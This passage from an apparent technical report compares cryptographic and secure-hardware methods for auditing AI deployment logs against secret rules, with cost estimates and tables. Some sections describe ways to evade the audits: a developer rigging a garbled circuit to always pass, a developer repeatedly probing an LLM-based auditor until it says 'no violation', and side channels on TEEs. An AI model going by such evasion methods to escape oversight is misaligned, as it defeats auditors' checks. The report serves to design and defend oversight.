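Packing reduces traffic far more, to 72 GB a day. A TRLWE ciphertext takes 8 KB and holds 1,024 bits, so each label needs only 8 bytes. The evaluator then has to extract the bits one at a time and convert each into a TRGSW ciphertext by circuit bootstrapping. Every event needs nine of these conversions, which alone would occupy about 600 machines at the speed of the 2022 workstation. The converted labels are also noisier, so Reverse has to refresh its states more often. Refreshing every 200 labels, as in the later glucose tests, increases its computation by about half.

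*Oblivious Monitoring for Discrete-Time STL via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* also moves work to the server by having it convert CKKS ciphertexts. Several clients can encrypt under one public key, which would help a developer whose model runs in many data centres.

The developer can shrink the upload most by encrypting the log with an ordinary cipher such as AES, whose ciphertexts are no longer than the data. The developer encrypts the AES key once with FHE and sends it to the evaluator, which then runs AES decryption under FHE, much as in bootstrapping. This cuts traffic to 1.1 GB a day. But AES has ten rounds, and an evaluator that uses multiplexers for the cipher's lookup tables has to convert every bit after every round, which takes about 90 conversions per event instead of nine. Cryptographers have designed other ciphers for this purpose, with fewer of the steps that are slow under FHE.

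| What the developer sends | Traffic per day | Extra conversions per event | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A TRGSW ciphertext for each label | 442 TB | None | Traffic |
| The same, with seeds | 221 TB | None | The developer needs the secret key |
| 1,024 labels in each TRLWE ciphertext | 72 GB | 9 | About 600 more workstations |
| AES ciphertexts | 1.1 GB | About 90 | About 6,000 more workstations |

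Packing looks like the best compromise, especially since conversion has become much faster since 2022.

### What graphics processors change

GPUs improve throughput far more than they reduce delay. In *High Throughput Meets Low Latency*, Agulló-Domingo, Pascoe and colleagues (2026) timed a one-bit bootstrapping in Zama's TFHE-rs library. It took 4.88 milliseconds on a Xeon server, 2.16 on an RTX 4090 (a consumer graphics card) and 0.93 on a B200 (a data-centre GPU), so the faster GPU cut the delay about fivefold.

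Batching gives much larger gains. The same paper cites BOLT-FHE, a GPU program that performs 40,166 bootstrappings a second on an RTX 4090. It processes them in batches of 16,384, so each batch takes about 0.4 seconds. Zama reports 189,000 bootstrappings a second for four-bit numbers on a machine with eight H100s.

These rates give a rough new estimate for the billion events. If a bootstrapping takes as much work as 100 multiplexers, and a circuit bootstrapping as much as two ordinary ones, which is about right for the methods of 2026, then the 3,510 multiplexers Reverse needs per event are equivalent to 35 bootstrappings. Block needs about two-thirds as much multiplexer work, plus five conversions equivalent to 10 bootstrappings, for a total of about 32 per event.

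| Hardware | Reverse | Block |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 workstation, one log at a time | 63 | 2,400 |
| 2022 workstation, many conversations at once | 37 | 400 |
| RTX 4090, at BOLT-FHE's rate | 10 | 9 or 10 |
| Machine with eight H100s, at Zama's rate | 2 or 3 | 2 |

Block's disadvantage almost disappears because it came from slow conversions that left most of the processor idle. If the developer packs its labels to save traffic, Reverse needs about 20 RTX 4090s instead of 10. With AES, Reverse needs nearly 70.

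The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that free-standing multiplexers run as efficiently as those inside a bootstrapping. Nobody has tested this for an automaton. The assumption is safer for conversions, which *BatchBoot* already handles in batches.

Memory could also become a problem. Reverse keeps 390 ciphertexts of 8 KB for each open conversation, or 3.2 MB. If conversations last ten minutes, about 350,000 are open at any time and together need 1.1 TB, but ten RTX 4090s have only 240 GB in total. Block carries a single 8 KB ciphertext from one event to the next, so the same 350,000 conversations would fit in 3 GB.

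### Advancing thousands of conversations together

Agulló-Domingo and colleagues' own method could be a better fit for a large audit. Functional bootstrapping applies a lookup table to a value while it refreshes the ciphertext. TFHE has long done this for one value at a time, and the CKKS version does it for thousands of values in one ciphertext. On an RTX 4090, one bit took 2.05 milliseconds and 16,384 bits took 5.24 milliseconds, or 3.13 million bits a second for the larger batch, which is 78 times BOLT-FHE's rate.

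An automaton is itself a lookup table, so the evaluator could run the same rule over many conversations at once:

1. Give every state a number s, and store the value 2s for each conversation in its own position of the ciphertext.
2. Add a ciphertext that holds the next label d of each conversation. Every position now holds 2s + d.
3. Bootstrap with the table f(2s + d) = 2δ(s, d), where δ is the automaton's transition table. Every position now holds twice the number of its next state.
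4. Repeat from step 2.

For the 390-state rule, 2s + d fits in ten bits. Evaluating a ten-bit table on 65,536 values took 77.6 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, so nine labels would take 0.7 seconds for that many events. A single card would process the billion events in about three hours. The evaluator holds the table unencrypted, so the rule is as secret as it is in Reverse and Block.

Nobody appears to have run an automaton this way. The conversations have to advance in step, so the developer must put each label in the right position and fill the gaps left by shorter conversations. The method is also slow for a single conversation. One ten-bit value took 20.4 milliseconds on the faster RTX PRO 6000, or 184 milliseconds for the nine labels of an event, compared with 5.44 milliseconds for Reverse on the old workstation.

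Large automata don't fit in the tables tested. The largest had 12 bits, enough for 2,048 states and one label, and the RTX 4090 ran out of memory on a full ciphertext of 12-bit values. The rule about three external messages in any 100 events has 161,701 states.

Errors should be rare, because Agulló-Domingo and colleagues chose settings that keep the chance of a wrong result below 2⁻⁴⁰. If that limit applies to each value, the nine billion lookups in a day have less than a 1% chance of producing any wrong states.

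### Dedicated chips

Chip designers have promised larger gains, mostly based on simulations. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues cite simulated chips that bootstrap a CKKS ciphertext in about a millisecond, but note that no such chips are on sale.

YATA is a research chip with an area of 5.93 mm², which Matsuoka and Sato had made in a 22-nanometre process. It performs blind rotation, the most demanding part of a TFHE bootstrapping, in 0.32 milliseconds. One chip would complete about 3,000 blind rotations a second, far fewer than BOLT-FHE on a GPU, but each result would arrive much sooner. That makes a chip of this type more useful for blocking outputs than for working through a log. Matsuoka also co-wrote the 2022 paper on encrypted automata, but YATA's published results don't include an encrypted automaton.

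Reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) are easier to obtain. *Towards a Functionally Complete and Parameterizable TFHE Processor* (Reyes Häusler, Ott and colleagues, 2025) presents an FPGA design that runs whole TFHE programs on the chip and completes 240% to 480% more bootstrappings per second than earlier designs.

The best-known project is Intel's Heracles. The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption, cryptography's holy grail, inching closer to mainstream use* reports that Intel demonstrated the chip in 2026 after a five-year programme, and that it computes on encrypted data about 5,000 times faster than Intel's best ordinary processors. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* cautions that the chip speeds up only certain calculations and is a proof of concept rather than a product. Neither article gives a time for TFHE multiplexers, so dividing the number of workstations by 5,000 would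 be a mistake.

DOT&E's *DPRIVE* (2023) describes a more ambitious programme, set up by the US defence research agency DARPA, to bring FHE within a factor of ten of the speed of unencrypted computation. An ordinary processor core can do nine table lookups in tens of nanoseconds, so Reverse would have to run the glucose rule more than 10,000 times faster to meet that target.

Software also keeps improving. Zama's *Reaching 1,000 confidential ERC-7984 transfers per second on GPU* reports a 2.6-fold gain on unchanged hardware, partly from faster bootstrapping and a year ahead of the company's roadmap. Gains of this size help an automaton over ready-made labels, though its feasibility no longer depends on them. They are far too small for encrypted classifiers, since even a thousandfold speed-up would leave an auditor needing the equivalent of 285 A100s to run BERT-base on every event.

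### Fewer verdicts and shorter logs

An auditor that doesn't need immediate verdicts can save a lot of computation by requesting fewer of them, which an extended version of Banno and colleagues' protocol allows.

If each conversation has its own automaton and forms a single block, the automaton always begins in the same known state. The evaluator then has nothing to convert, so Block becomes the same as Offline. Offline updates no more states than Reverse does for this rule, so a verdict at the end of every conversation should take at most the 63 workstations of the first estimate instead of 2,400. The auditor learns of a violation minutes late, which rarely matters for a report.

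Overnight processing removes the need for spare machines at busy hours and makes it easier to fill large batches, though the total work stays the same. The evaluator has to store the day's labels until the overnight run. This is another reason to pack them, since packing shrinks them from 442 TB to 72 GB, which fits on one disk.

The developer could instead reduce each conversation to a single event, with labels such as "sent an external message" and "the user consented". The log shrinks by a factor of 20, and Reverse needs only four workstations. But this loses the order of events within the conversation, so an auditor could no longer tell whether consent came before or after the message. The developer could apply that part of the rule itself, but then it would know the rule and could lie about the result.

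This kind of summary saves less computation for classifiers, because the whole conversation still has to be processed. Park and colleagues point out that the time for some parts of encrypted inference grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the time for attention grows with the square of that number. One pass over a 20-message conversation can therefore take longer than 20 separate passes over the individual messages.

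An encrypted count hides which conversations broke the rule. The evaluator adds up the verdicts under encryption, and the key holder decrypts only the total, such as 3 violations in 1,000 conversations. Adding ordinary verdict bits doesn't give a count, because two 1s give 0, as in the toy scheme with whole numbers. The evaluator therefore first bootstraps each verdict into a format with room for larger numbers. This adds one bootstrapping per conversation, which is little compared with the 70,200 multiplexers that 20 events need. The key holder then decrypts 50,000 totals a day instead of 50 million verdicts. If a total is too high, the auditor has to ask for the individual verdicts in that group to find the cause.

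### Random samples

Sampling reduces computation the most. If a fraction p of conversations break the rule, an auditor needs to check about 3/p random conversations for a 95% chance of finding a violation. At one violation per 10,000 conversations, the sample is about 30,000 conversations, regardless of the service's size. With 20 events per conversation, that is 600,000 events. One 2022 workstation would process them in about 54 minutes with Reverse, or 34 hours with Block and a verdict after every event.

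| Conversations that break the rule | Sample for a 95% chance | Reverse, one workstation | Block, one workstation | Traffic without packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 minutes | 3.4 hours | 27 GB |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 54 minutes | 34 hours | 265 GB |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 3.8 days | 144 days | 27 TB |

Sampling also makes encrypted classifiers feasible. BERT-base takes about 5 seconds per event on eight H100s, so one eight-GPU machine would process the 600,000 events in 34 days, and ten machines could do it in half a week. An auditor who wants a secret classifier that the developer can't falsify could run one on a monthly sample, though not on the whole log.

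As with sampled proofs, the developer must commit to the full log before the auditor draws the sample. The developer then needs to encrypt only the sampled conversations.

If the rule depends on the order of events, the auditor has to sample whole conversations. Under the consent rule, a violation involves at least two events: the arrival of personal data and the message that follows. If the auditor picked 1% of events independently, it would catch both events in only about one of every 10,000 violations. It would also flag some innocent agents, because the sample could include the data and the message but leave out the consent between them.

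For the same reason, checking a rule about a user's behaviour over several weeks requires a sample of accounts. A user who spreads a dangerous request over ten conversations may look harmless in each of them, and a random sample of conversations would almost never include all ten.

A sample with no violations is little evidence against rare disasters. If 30,000 conversations contain no violation, the auditor can be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. But in a service with 50 million conversations a day, there could still be almost 5,000 violations daily. If only one conversation that day helped someone build a weapon, the sample would have a 0.06% chance of including it. When a single violation could be this serious, the auditor has to check every conversation, which at this scale is possible only with labels that the developer computes.

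## Garbled circuits, secret sharing and secure hardware compared

Garbled circuits, secret sharing and secure hardware can also check a hidden log against a hidden specification, without most of FHE's computation. Instead, garbled circuits require the developer to prepare new encrypted material for every event. Secret sharing requires several organisations that don't collude, and secure hardware requires a chip that both the developer and the auditor trust.

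### Garbled circuits

A garbled circuit is an encrypted network of logic gates that works only once, so Henzinger and colleagues use a new one for each event. The developer encrypts the circuit, the auditor runs it, and only the auditor learns the verdict.

Each wire in the circuit carries one bit. For every wire, the developer picks two random strings, one that stands for 0 and one that stands for 1. Suppose a gate has input wires A and B and output wire C, and computes NAND ("not both"), which gives 0 only if both inputs are 1. The developer encrypts one of C's two strings for each combination of inputs:

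| A | B | Output | String inside the ciphertext | Strings that open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | C₁ | A₀ and B₀ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | C₁ | A₀ and B₁ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | C₁ | A₁ and B₀ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | C₀ | A₁ and B₁ |

The auditor receives the four ciphertexts in random order, with one string for each input wire. If it holds A₁ and B₀, it can open only the ciphertext in the third row, where it finds C₁. This string looks random, so the auditor can't tell that it stands for 1, but it can use the string to open the next gate. Each plaintext ends in a hundred 1s, so the auditor can recognize when it has opened the right ciphertext.

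A full check works like this:

1. For each event, the developer picks new strings and encrypts every gate.
2. It sends the auditor the encrypted gates, the strings that match the event's labels, and both strings for the last wire, marked "violation" and "no violation".
3. The auditor opens the gates in order and reads the verdict from the last wire.
4. The auditor now also has one string for each bit of the rule's new state. The developer uses the same strings for the state at the start of the next event, so the auditor can continue without knowing the state.

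The developer sends one message per event. Before the first event, the auditor gets the strings for its starting state through oblivious transfer, a protocol in which one party fetches one of two strings from the other without revealing which.

A standard garbled circuit is enough if both sides know the specification. In that standard design, the developer needs to know which wires connect in order to encrypt the gates, so the auditor has to hide the wiring to keep the specification secret from the developer. Henzinger and colleagues build the version with hidden wiring entirely from NAND gates, so two rules with the same number of gates differ only in their wiring.

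A toy example with remainders after division by 23 shows how the auditor hides a connection. Suppose the output of gate 1 feeds an input of gate 2. The auditor gives the output the number 4 and picks a secret exponent, 3. It gives gate 2's input the number 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. The developer sees 4 and 18 in long lists of such numbers and doesn't know that they belong together. It picks two secret exponents of its own, say 2 for the bit 0 and 5 for the bit 1, and uses them to make the strings:

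| Wire | Number | String for 0 | String for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of gate 1 | 4 | 4² → 16 | 4⁵ → 12 |
| Input of gate 2 | 18 | 18² → 2 | 18⁵ → 3 |

If the auditor opens gate 1 and finds 12, it raises 12 to its secret exponent and gets 12³ = 1,728, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. That is the correct string for gate 2, because (4⁵)³ and (4³)⁵ are the same number. The developer could find the connection by trial and error with numbers this small, but cryptographers assume that it can't with numbers of 1,024 bits or more. This is called the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. The developer learns only how many gates the rule has.

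### Rules with too many states

A circuit stores the state as a binary number, so 32 wires can represent more than four billion states. An automaton has to list every state separately. Henzinger and colleagues timed their hidden version on a laptop, with 1,024-bit numbers, and compared it with the FHE algorithms that Banno and colleagues ran on a 32-core workstation:

| Rule | States in the automaton | Gates in the circuit | Garbled circuits, per event | FHE automaton, per event |
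|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of 1s is a multiple of 500 | 500 | 146 | 0.30 s | About 2 ms |
| Glucose at most 350 from minute 100 to 700 | 11,126 | 118 | 0.24 s | 0.18 s (Block) |
| The third timed glucose rule | 7,026 | 89 | 0.23 s | 0.05 s (Block) |
| Door rule | At least 2³² | 7,127 | 18.94 s | 10 hours (estimate) |
| Lock rule | At least 2³⁰⁰ | 5,700 | 19.96 s | A million years (estimate) |

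The door rule covers an office building with two types of employee, and the monitor raises an alarm if there are ever fewer type A employees inside than type B. The lock rule covers a program with 300 locks, and the program may not lock or unlock any of them twice in a row.

The two methods run on different hardware and give the parties different roles. The garbled-circuit times include both parties' work, and the auditor learns the verdict at the end, while the FHE times include only the server's work, and the client ends up with the verdict.

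The estimates for the last two rules need more caution. The 10 hours come from scaling the FHE time for the glucose rule with 2.9 million reversed states in proportion to the number of states. The same scaling gives more than 10⁷⁷ years for the lock rule, so "a million years" is far too low. But each lock can have its own small automaton, as with the twenty customers in the consent rule, so the lock rule doesn't have to run as one automaton. Three hundred automata of about ten states each need some 6,000 multiplexers per event, which take less than 10 milliseconds on the 2022 workstation. Merging the 300 verdicts into one might add a tenth of a second.

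The door rule doesn't split up like this, because it adds and compares numbers from all the doors. However, FHE can run a circuit instead of an automaton, with one ordinary bootstrapping per gate. At 13 milliseconds each, the 7,127 gates would take 93 seconds on one processor core, or perhaps a few seconds on 32 cores if enough gates can run at once. This is also an estimate, but it suggests that the 10 hours come from using an automaton for a rule that doesn't suit one.

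An AI agent's spending limit has the same problem as the door rule. To track spending up to $1 million to the cent, an automaton needs 100 million states. A circuit needs 27 wires for the running total and several hundred gates to add each payment and compare the total with the limit. At the laptop's speed, the circuit would take one or two seconds per payment.

Garbled circuits also make it easier to hide which labels the auditor's rule uses. Henzinger and colleagues found that adding data the rule doesn't use barely increased the running time. Each unused label added as a decoy adds one 128-byte string, compared with 48 KB for a label in the FHE protocol.

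The main weakness is that the developer prepares the circuit. A malicious developer could put the string for "no violation" in all four ciphertexts of the last gate, and every log would pass. Henzinger and colleagues suggest, but haven't built, a protocol with some chance of catching a cheat in each round, so that a developer who cheats repeatedly would almost certainly be caught.

The method is also slow for large logs. At 0.24 seconds per event, processing a billion events a day would take about 2,800 such laptops running continuously, with the developer doing most of the computation. US government standards now call for numbers of at least 2,048 bits, which would take even longer to process.

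### Secret sharing among several monitors

Garbled circuits are slow largely because two parties who distrust each other have to do everything with encryption. Karimi and colleagues replace the single auditor with several machines, each receiving a piece of the data that is meaningless on its own.

Suppose the developer wants to split the number 200 among three machines. It picks two pieces at random, 90 and 177, and chooses 189 as the third so that the pieces add up to 456, which is 200 after subtracting 256. Any two pieces look random, so recovering the number takes all three. To add two shared numbers, each machine adds its own pieces without communicating with the others.

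Multiplication requires the machines to exchange messages. In one standard method, they prepare a "triple" in advance, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c, all in shared form so that no machine knows them. To multiply the secrets x and y, the machines reveal only e = x − a and f = y − b, which look random because a and b are. They then compute pieces of

xy = c + eb + fa + ef.

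For example, if x = 6, y = 7, a = 4 and b = 9, then e = 2 and f = −2. The formula gives 36 + 18 − 8 − 4 = 42, which is 6 × 7. Each multiplication uses up one triple. To compare two numbers, the machines first convert them into shared bits.

For each event, the protocol has three steps:

1. The developer splits the event's data and sends one piece to each machine.
2. The machines apply the rule to their pieces, which gives them pieces of the new state and pieces of the verdict.
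3. They put the pieces of the verdict together and keep the pieces of the state for the next event.

This was much faster than garbled circuits:

| Rule | Time per event | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Door rule, 10 doors | 0.07 s | 0.013 MB |
| Door rule, 1,000 doors | 0.18 s | 0.58 MB |
| Lock rule, 100 locks | 0.16 s | 0.36 MB |
| Lock rule, 300 locks | 0.43 s | 1.07 MB |
| Lock rule, 1,000 locks | 1.27 s | 3.56 MB |
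| A timed glucose rule | 0.08 s | 0.002 MB |

For 300 locks, secret sharing was about 46 times faster than garbled circuits on the laptop. The lock rule takes longer than the door rule because it is mostly logical operations on bits, while the door rule is mostly addition. Karimi and colleagues also tested a rule that a car must stay inside a slowly expanding sphere, which requires multiplying secret numbers. This rule took 0.06 seconds per event in four dimensions and 0.18 seconds in 1,024.

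These times exclude the preparation of the triples and depend on a stronger assumption than the theorems do. Under the theorems, the log stays private as long as at least one machine is honest. The experiments used three machines, under the assumption that no two of them pool their information. The paper calls the requirement an "honest majority" but explains it as one honest machine, although a majority of three machines is two.

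The difference matters because any two machines in the tested version could reconstruct the log. That version used Shamir's method, which makes each secret a point on a random line, as in the earlier split-key example. Multiplying two lines gives a parabola, which three machines can determine because they hold three points. To protect the log from two colluding machines, each secret must lie on a parabola instead. The product of two parabolas takes five points to determine, and there are only three machines.

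Three machines can still multiply with triples in that case, but the triples take more work to make. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* gives a formula for the traffic needed to make them with MASCOT, a protocol that tolerates a dishonest majority. With three machines and the 128-bit numbers from the experiments, each triple takes about 16 KB, so the 4,500 triples used in the test with ten doors would take 73 MB.

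In an AI audit, the three machines could belong to the auditor, a regulator and a privacy organisation. The developer can't run one of them, because every machine has access to the specification. Any two organisations could secretly cooperate to read the whole log without the third noticing. FHE with a separate key holder has a similar weakness, but the key holder only has to decrypt verdicts, while every organisation in a secret-sharing scheme has to help process each event.

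### Rules with exact times

All these methods treat the log as a sequence of steps. But some rules depend on exact times, such as "after a warning, the harm score must fall below 0.70 within 60 seconds", and events don't arrive at regular intervals. Dense-time signal temporal logic handles such rules by allowing any real number as a timestamp. Its formulas have no equivalent finite automaton, so the FHE algorithms don't apply.

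*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* presents a two-party protocol for these rules. One party holds the timestamped log and the other holds the formula. Both learn a robustness score, which is positive if the log satisfies the rule, negative if it breaks the rule, and larger in magnitude the wider the margin. If the lowest harm score in the 60 seconds after a warning is 0.62, the robustness is 0.08.

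The protocol fills in a table under encryption, with one row for each timestamp and one column for each part of the formula. The parties compute each entry from entries they have already computed, and the last entry is the score for the whole formula. Since the formula is secret, they have to compute every possible operator (such as "and", "or" and "until") for each entry and then select the right result. They also pad the formula to a fixed size, so the log's owner learns only the formula's maximum size.

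Checking a log of 250 readings took 1.59 seconds for the full logic, or 0.13 seconds if every time limit in the formula covered the entire log. These times exclude preparation. For the full logic, setting up the protocol took another 9.31 seconds, and the parties had to generate about 4.2 GB of random data in advance. The work grows with the square of the log's length, so a log of 1,000 readings would take around 25 seconds to check and require about 67 GB of random data.

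The test logs contained aircraft altitudes. The protocol needs the complete log before it can start, so it suits a report on a finished conversation better than continuous monitoring. It also requires both parties to be semi-honest.

In an audit with secret rules, revealing the robustness score would show the developer how close its system came to a violation, which would help it find a secret threshold much more than a yes-or-no verdict would. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness-Guided Testing* (Koll, Abbas and Rosulek, 2026) describes a system that hides the score from both parties and uses it to choose the next test. The developer learns only which input to try. Choosing a test took less than 80 milliseconds, at most six times as long as without privacy. The search works on numerical inputs, such as a bicycle's steering and acceleration, and would need a different way of generating tests for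 a language model.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor where a program can run while the computer's owner cannot read or change its data. The chip encrypts the memory and detects tampering. It also provides attestation, a signed statement of which program it has loaded, and outsiders can trace the signature to the chip's manufacturer. Recent Nvidia GPUs extend this protection to large AI models.

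An audit in a TEE could work as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that reads a log and a set of rules and releases only the verdict. Each computes the program's hash.
2. The TEE loads the program, and the chip signs its hash together with a new public key.
3. Both sides check the signature and compare the hash with their own.
4. The developer encrypts the log with the TEE's key, and the auditor does the same with the rules.
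5. The program decrypts both inside the TEE, runs the rules and releases the verdict.

Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, use similar steps for private chats with a language model. Their messages also carry one-time numbers so an attacker can't resend an old message.

The program works on unencrypted data inside the TEE, so it runs at nearly normal speed. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput for language models on Nvidia's H100, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200. The loss can matter more under heavy load. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests with TEE protection on.

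Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, reduced the performance loss from confidential computing to 1–3% on B200 GPUs, compared with 30–40% with standard software. They work for a company that specialises in confidential computing, and they measured speed rather than security. Most of the avoidable loss came from the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Each command took about 12 microseconds longer because it passed through an encrypted channel. In their test program, generating a token required 181 commands and took 2.41 times as long with the protection on. Bundling the commands into one reduced this to 1.04 times.

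At this speed, an auditor can run a classifier on every event. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about two trillion operations to process 128 tokens, which takes an H100 roughly 5 milliseconds at 40% of its peak speed. A billion events a day would need about 60 H100s, compared with two million GPUs for the same classifier under FHE.

### The auditor in a box

The "auditor in a box" proposal runs an open-source language model inside a TEE as the auditor. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes the protocol. The monitor and the monitored party both sign a plan that fixes what the model will check. The TEE runs only what is in the plan, and any change needs new signatures from both.

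In the plan, ordinary code rather than the language model controls what leaves the TEE, and it can restrict the output to a single bit per run even if someone tricks the model. The developer can also keep its logs encrypted with a key that only the TEE holds, which lets the model look for patterns across many conversations without giving anyone else access to them.

The specification can stay secret even though both parties read the plan they sign. The plan can require the box to check the secret rules against a published policy before it runs them. If the policy were "look only for help with biological weapons", the box would reject a rule that searched for political opinions. This would implement the compromise of publishing the principle and hiding the details. The same technique could help when the developer hides its rules from the auditor, because the box could first test them on examples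 of violations and reject rules that never raise an alarm.

The proposal also lets an accused party appeal a mistaken flag by sending the box more context. The model then evaluates the case again. To discourage people from appealing until they find wording that works, a public ledger records every failed attempt.

The language model is the weak point, because the developer can download the same model and try different text on it until the model outputs "no violation". This attack doesn't work on an automaton that reads tool calls. The existing prototype runs example plans in a real TEE, but no AI company appears to have used it on its own deployment logs.

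### Trials on AI evaluations

Companies have tried TEEs for the related task of testing models. *Attestable Audits* (2025), an early example, describes a prototype that loads a model, a benchmark and the test code into a TEE, runs the test and publishes a signed result. The prototype used Llama 3.1, whose weights are public.

In August 2026, Google announced the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the test questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, tested it first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI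 Safety Institute had tried the same software, PySyft, with GPT-2 and public test data, so neither side had secrets at risk.

The 2026 trial shows that a developer and an evaluator can agree on a program and run it on secret material from both sides. To audit deployment logs, the auditor would also have to know that the log is complete. The trial also differed from an ideal audit because it ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the hardware to keep their material hidden from Google.

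NIST, the US standards institute, has announced that its AI centre, CAISI, will work with OpenMined on methods for private evaluation. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes using a trusted execution environment (TEE) to give evaluators information about a model's internal computations without giving them its weights.

### What can go wrong with the hardware

FHE relies on mathematics to keep the log secret, while a TEE relies on a physical device and its manufacturer. Attackers can sometimes learn a TEE's secrets from side channels, such as how long an operation takes or which parts of memory a program uses. Nvidia turns off precise timers and profiling tools in protected mode for this reason. Someone with physical access can also attach equipment to the machine, and the AI developer may have that access if it owns the data centre where the audit runs.

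A broken TEE could do more damage than a mistake in one encrypted computation, since the TEE holds the log and the rules in readable form. An attacker who steals the chip's signing key could produce a false attestation and persuade both sides to send their secrets to an ordinary computer. Even with a secure chip, an error in the agreed program could release too much information.

Rivals such as the US and China may not accept any chip that the other side could have tampered with. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that the developer first commit to its records, and that the verifier later pick a random sample for the developer to open in a secure environment. The design repeats each computation and cross-checks the results, so the two sides don't have to trust the same digital hardware.

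### Choosing a method

| Method | Who learns the verdict | What the parties must trust | Rules that fit | Time per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHE automaton (Banno and colleagues) | The key holder, which is the developer in the published protocol | The auditor runs the rules, and the key holder reports the result | Rules with few states, or timed rules with few possible states at any moment | 2–5 ms for small rules, 49–184 ms for timed ones |
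| Garbled circuits (Henzinger and colleagues) | The auditor | Both sides follow the protocol | Counts, sums and comparisons | 0.23–0.30 s for simple rules, 19–20 s for the door and lock rules |
| Secret sharing (Karimi and colleagues) | All the monitoring machines | The machines follow the protocol, and no two of the three collude | Counts, sums, products and comparisons | 0.06–1.27 s, plus preparation |
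| Dense-time protocol | Both sides, as a score | Both sides follow the protocol | Exact time limits in a finished log | 0.13–1.59 s for a log of 250 readings, plus preparation |
| Secure hardware | Whoever the agreed program sends it to | The chip, its manufacturer and the program | Anything a program or classifier can check | Normal speed, with 1–8% lower throughput if set up well |

None of these methods checks that the log is true, so they all need the same receipts, signatures and proofs as an FHE audit.

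Secure hardware is the only one of these methods that could check every reply of a large service against rules that depend on what the reply means. Secret sharing is the fastest cryptographic option for running totals, provided the auditor can find independent partners.

FHE is the better choice for small rules over ready-made labels, especially if the developer and the auditor can't agree on a chip or three independent organisations to trust. On the 500-state counter, the slower of its two algorithms took about 2 milliseconds per event, compared with 0.30 seconds for garbled circuits, though part of that gap comes from FHE running on better hardware. The developer also has less to do, since it only has to encrypt its labels.

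FHE also suits audits in which the rules change. The auditor can write a new rule a year after receiving the encrypted log and run it on the old data, needing outside help only to decrypt the verdict. With garbled circuits, the developer would have to prepare the whole log again. FHE is also preferable to garbled circuits with hidden wiring when the log must stay secret for decades. Those circuits rely on the Diffie–Hellman assumption, which a large quantum computer could break, while cryptographers expect the mathematics behind FHE to resist quantum attacks.

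An auditor could also combine the methods, for example by keeping the FHE key in a TEE that decrypts only verdicts. An attacker who broke into the TEE would get the key but would still need the encrypted log, which the auditor would keep on a different machine.
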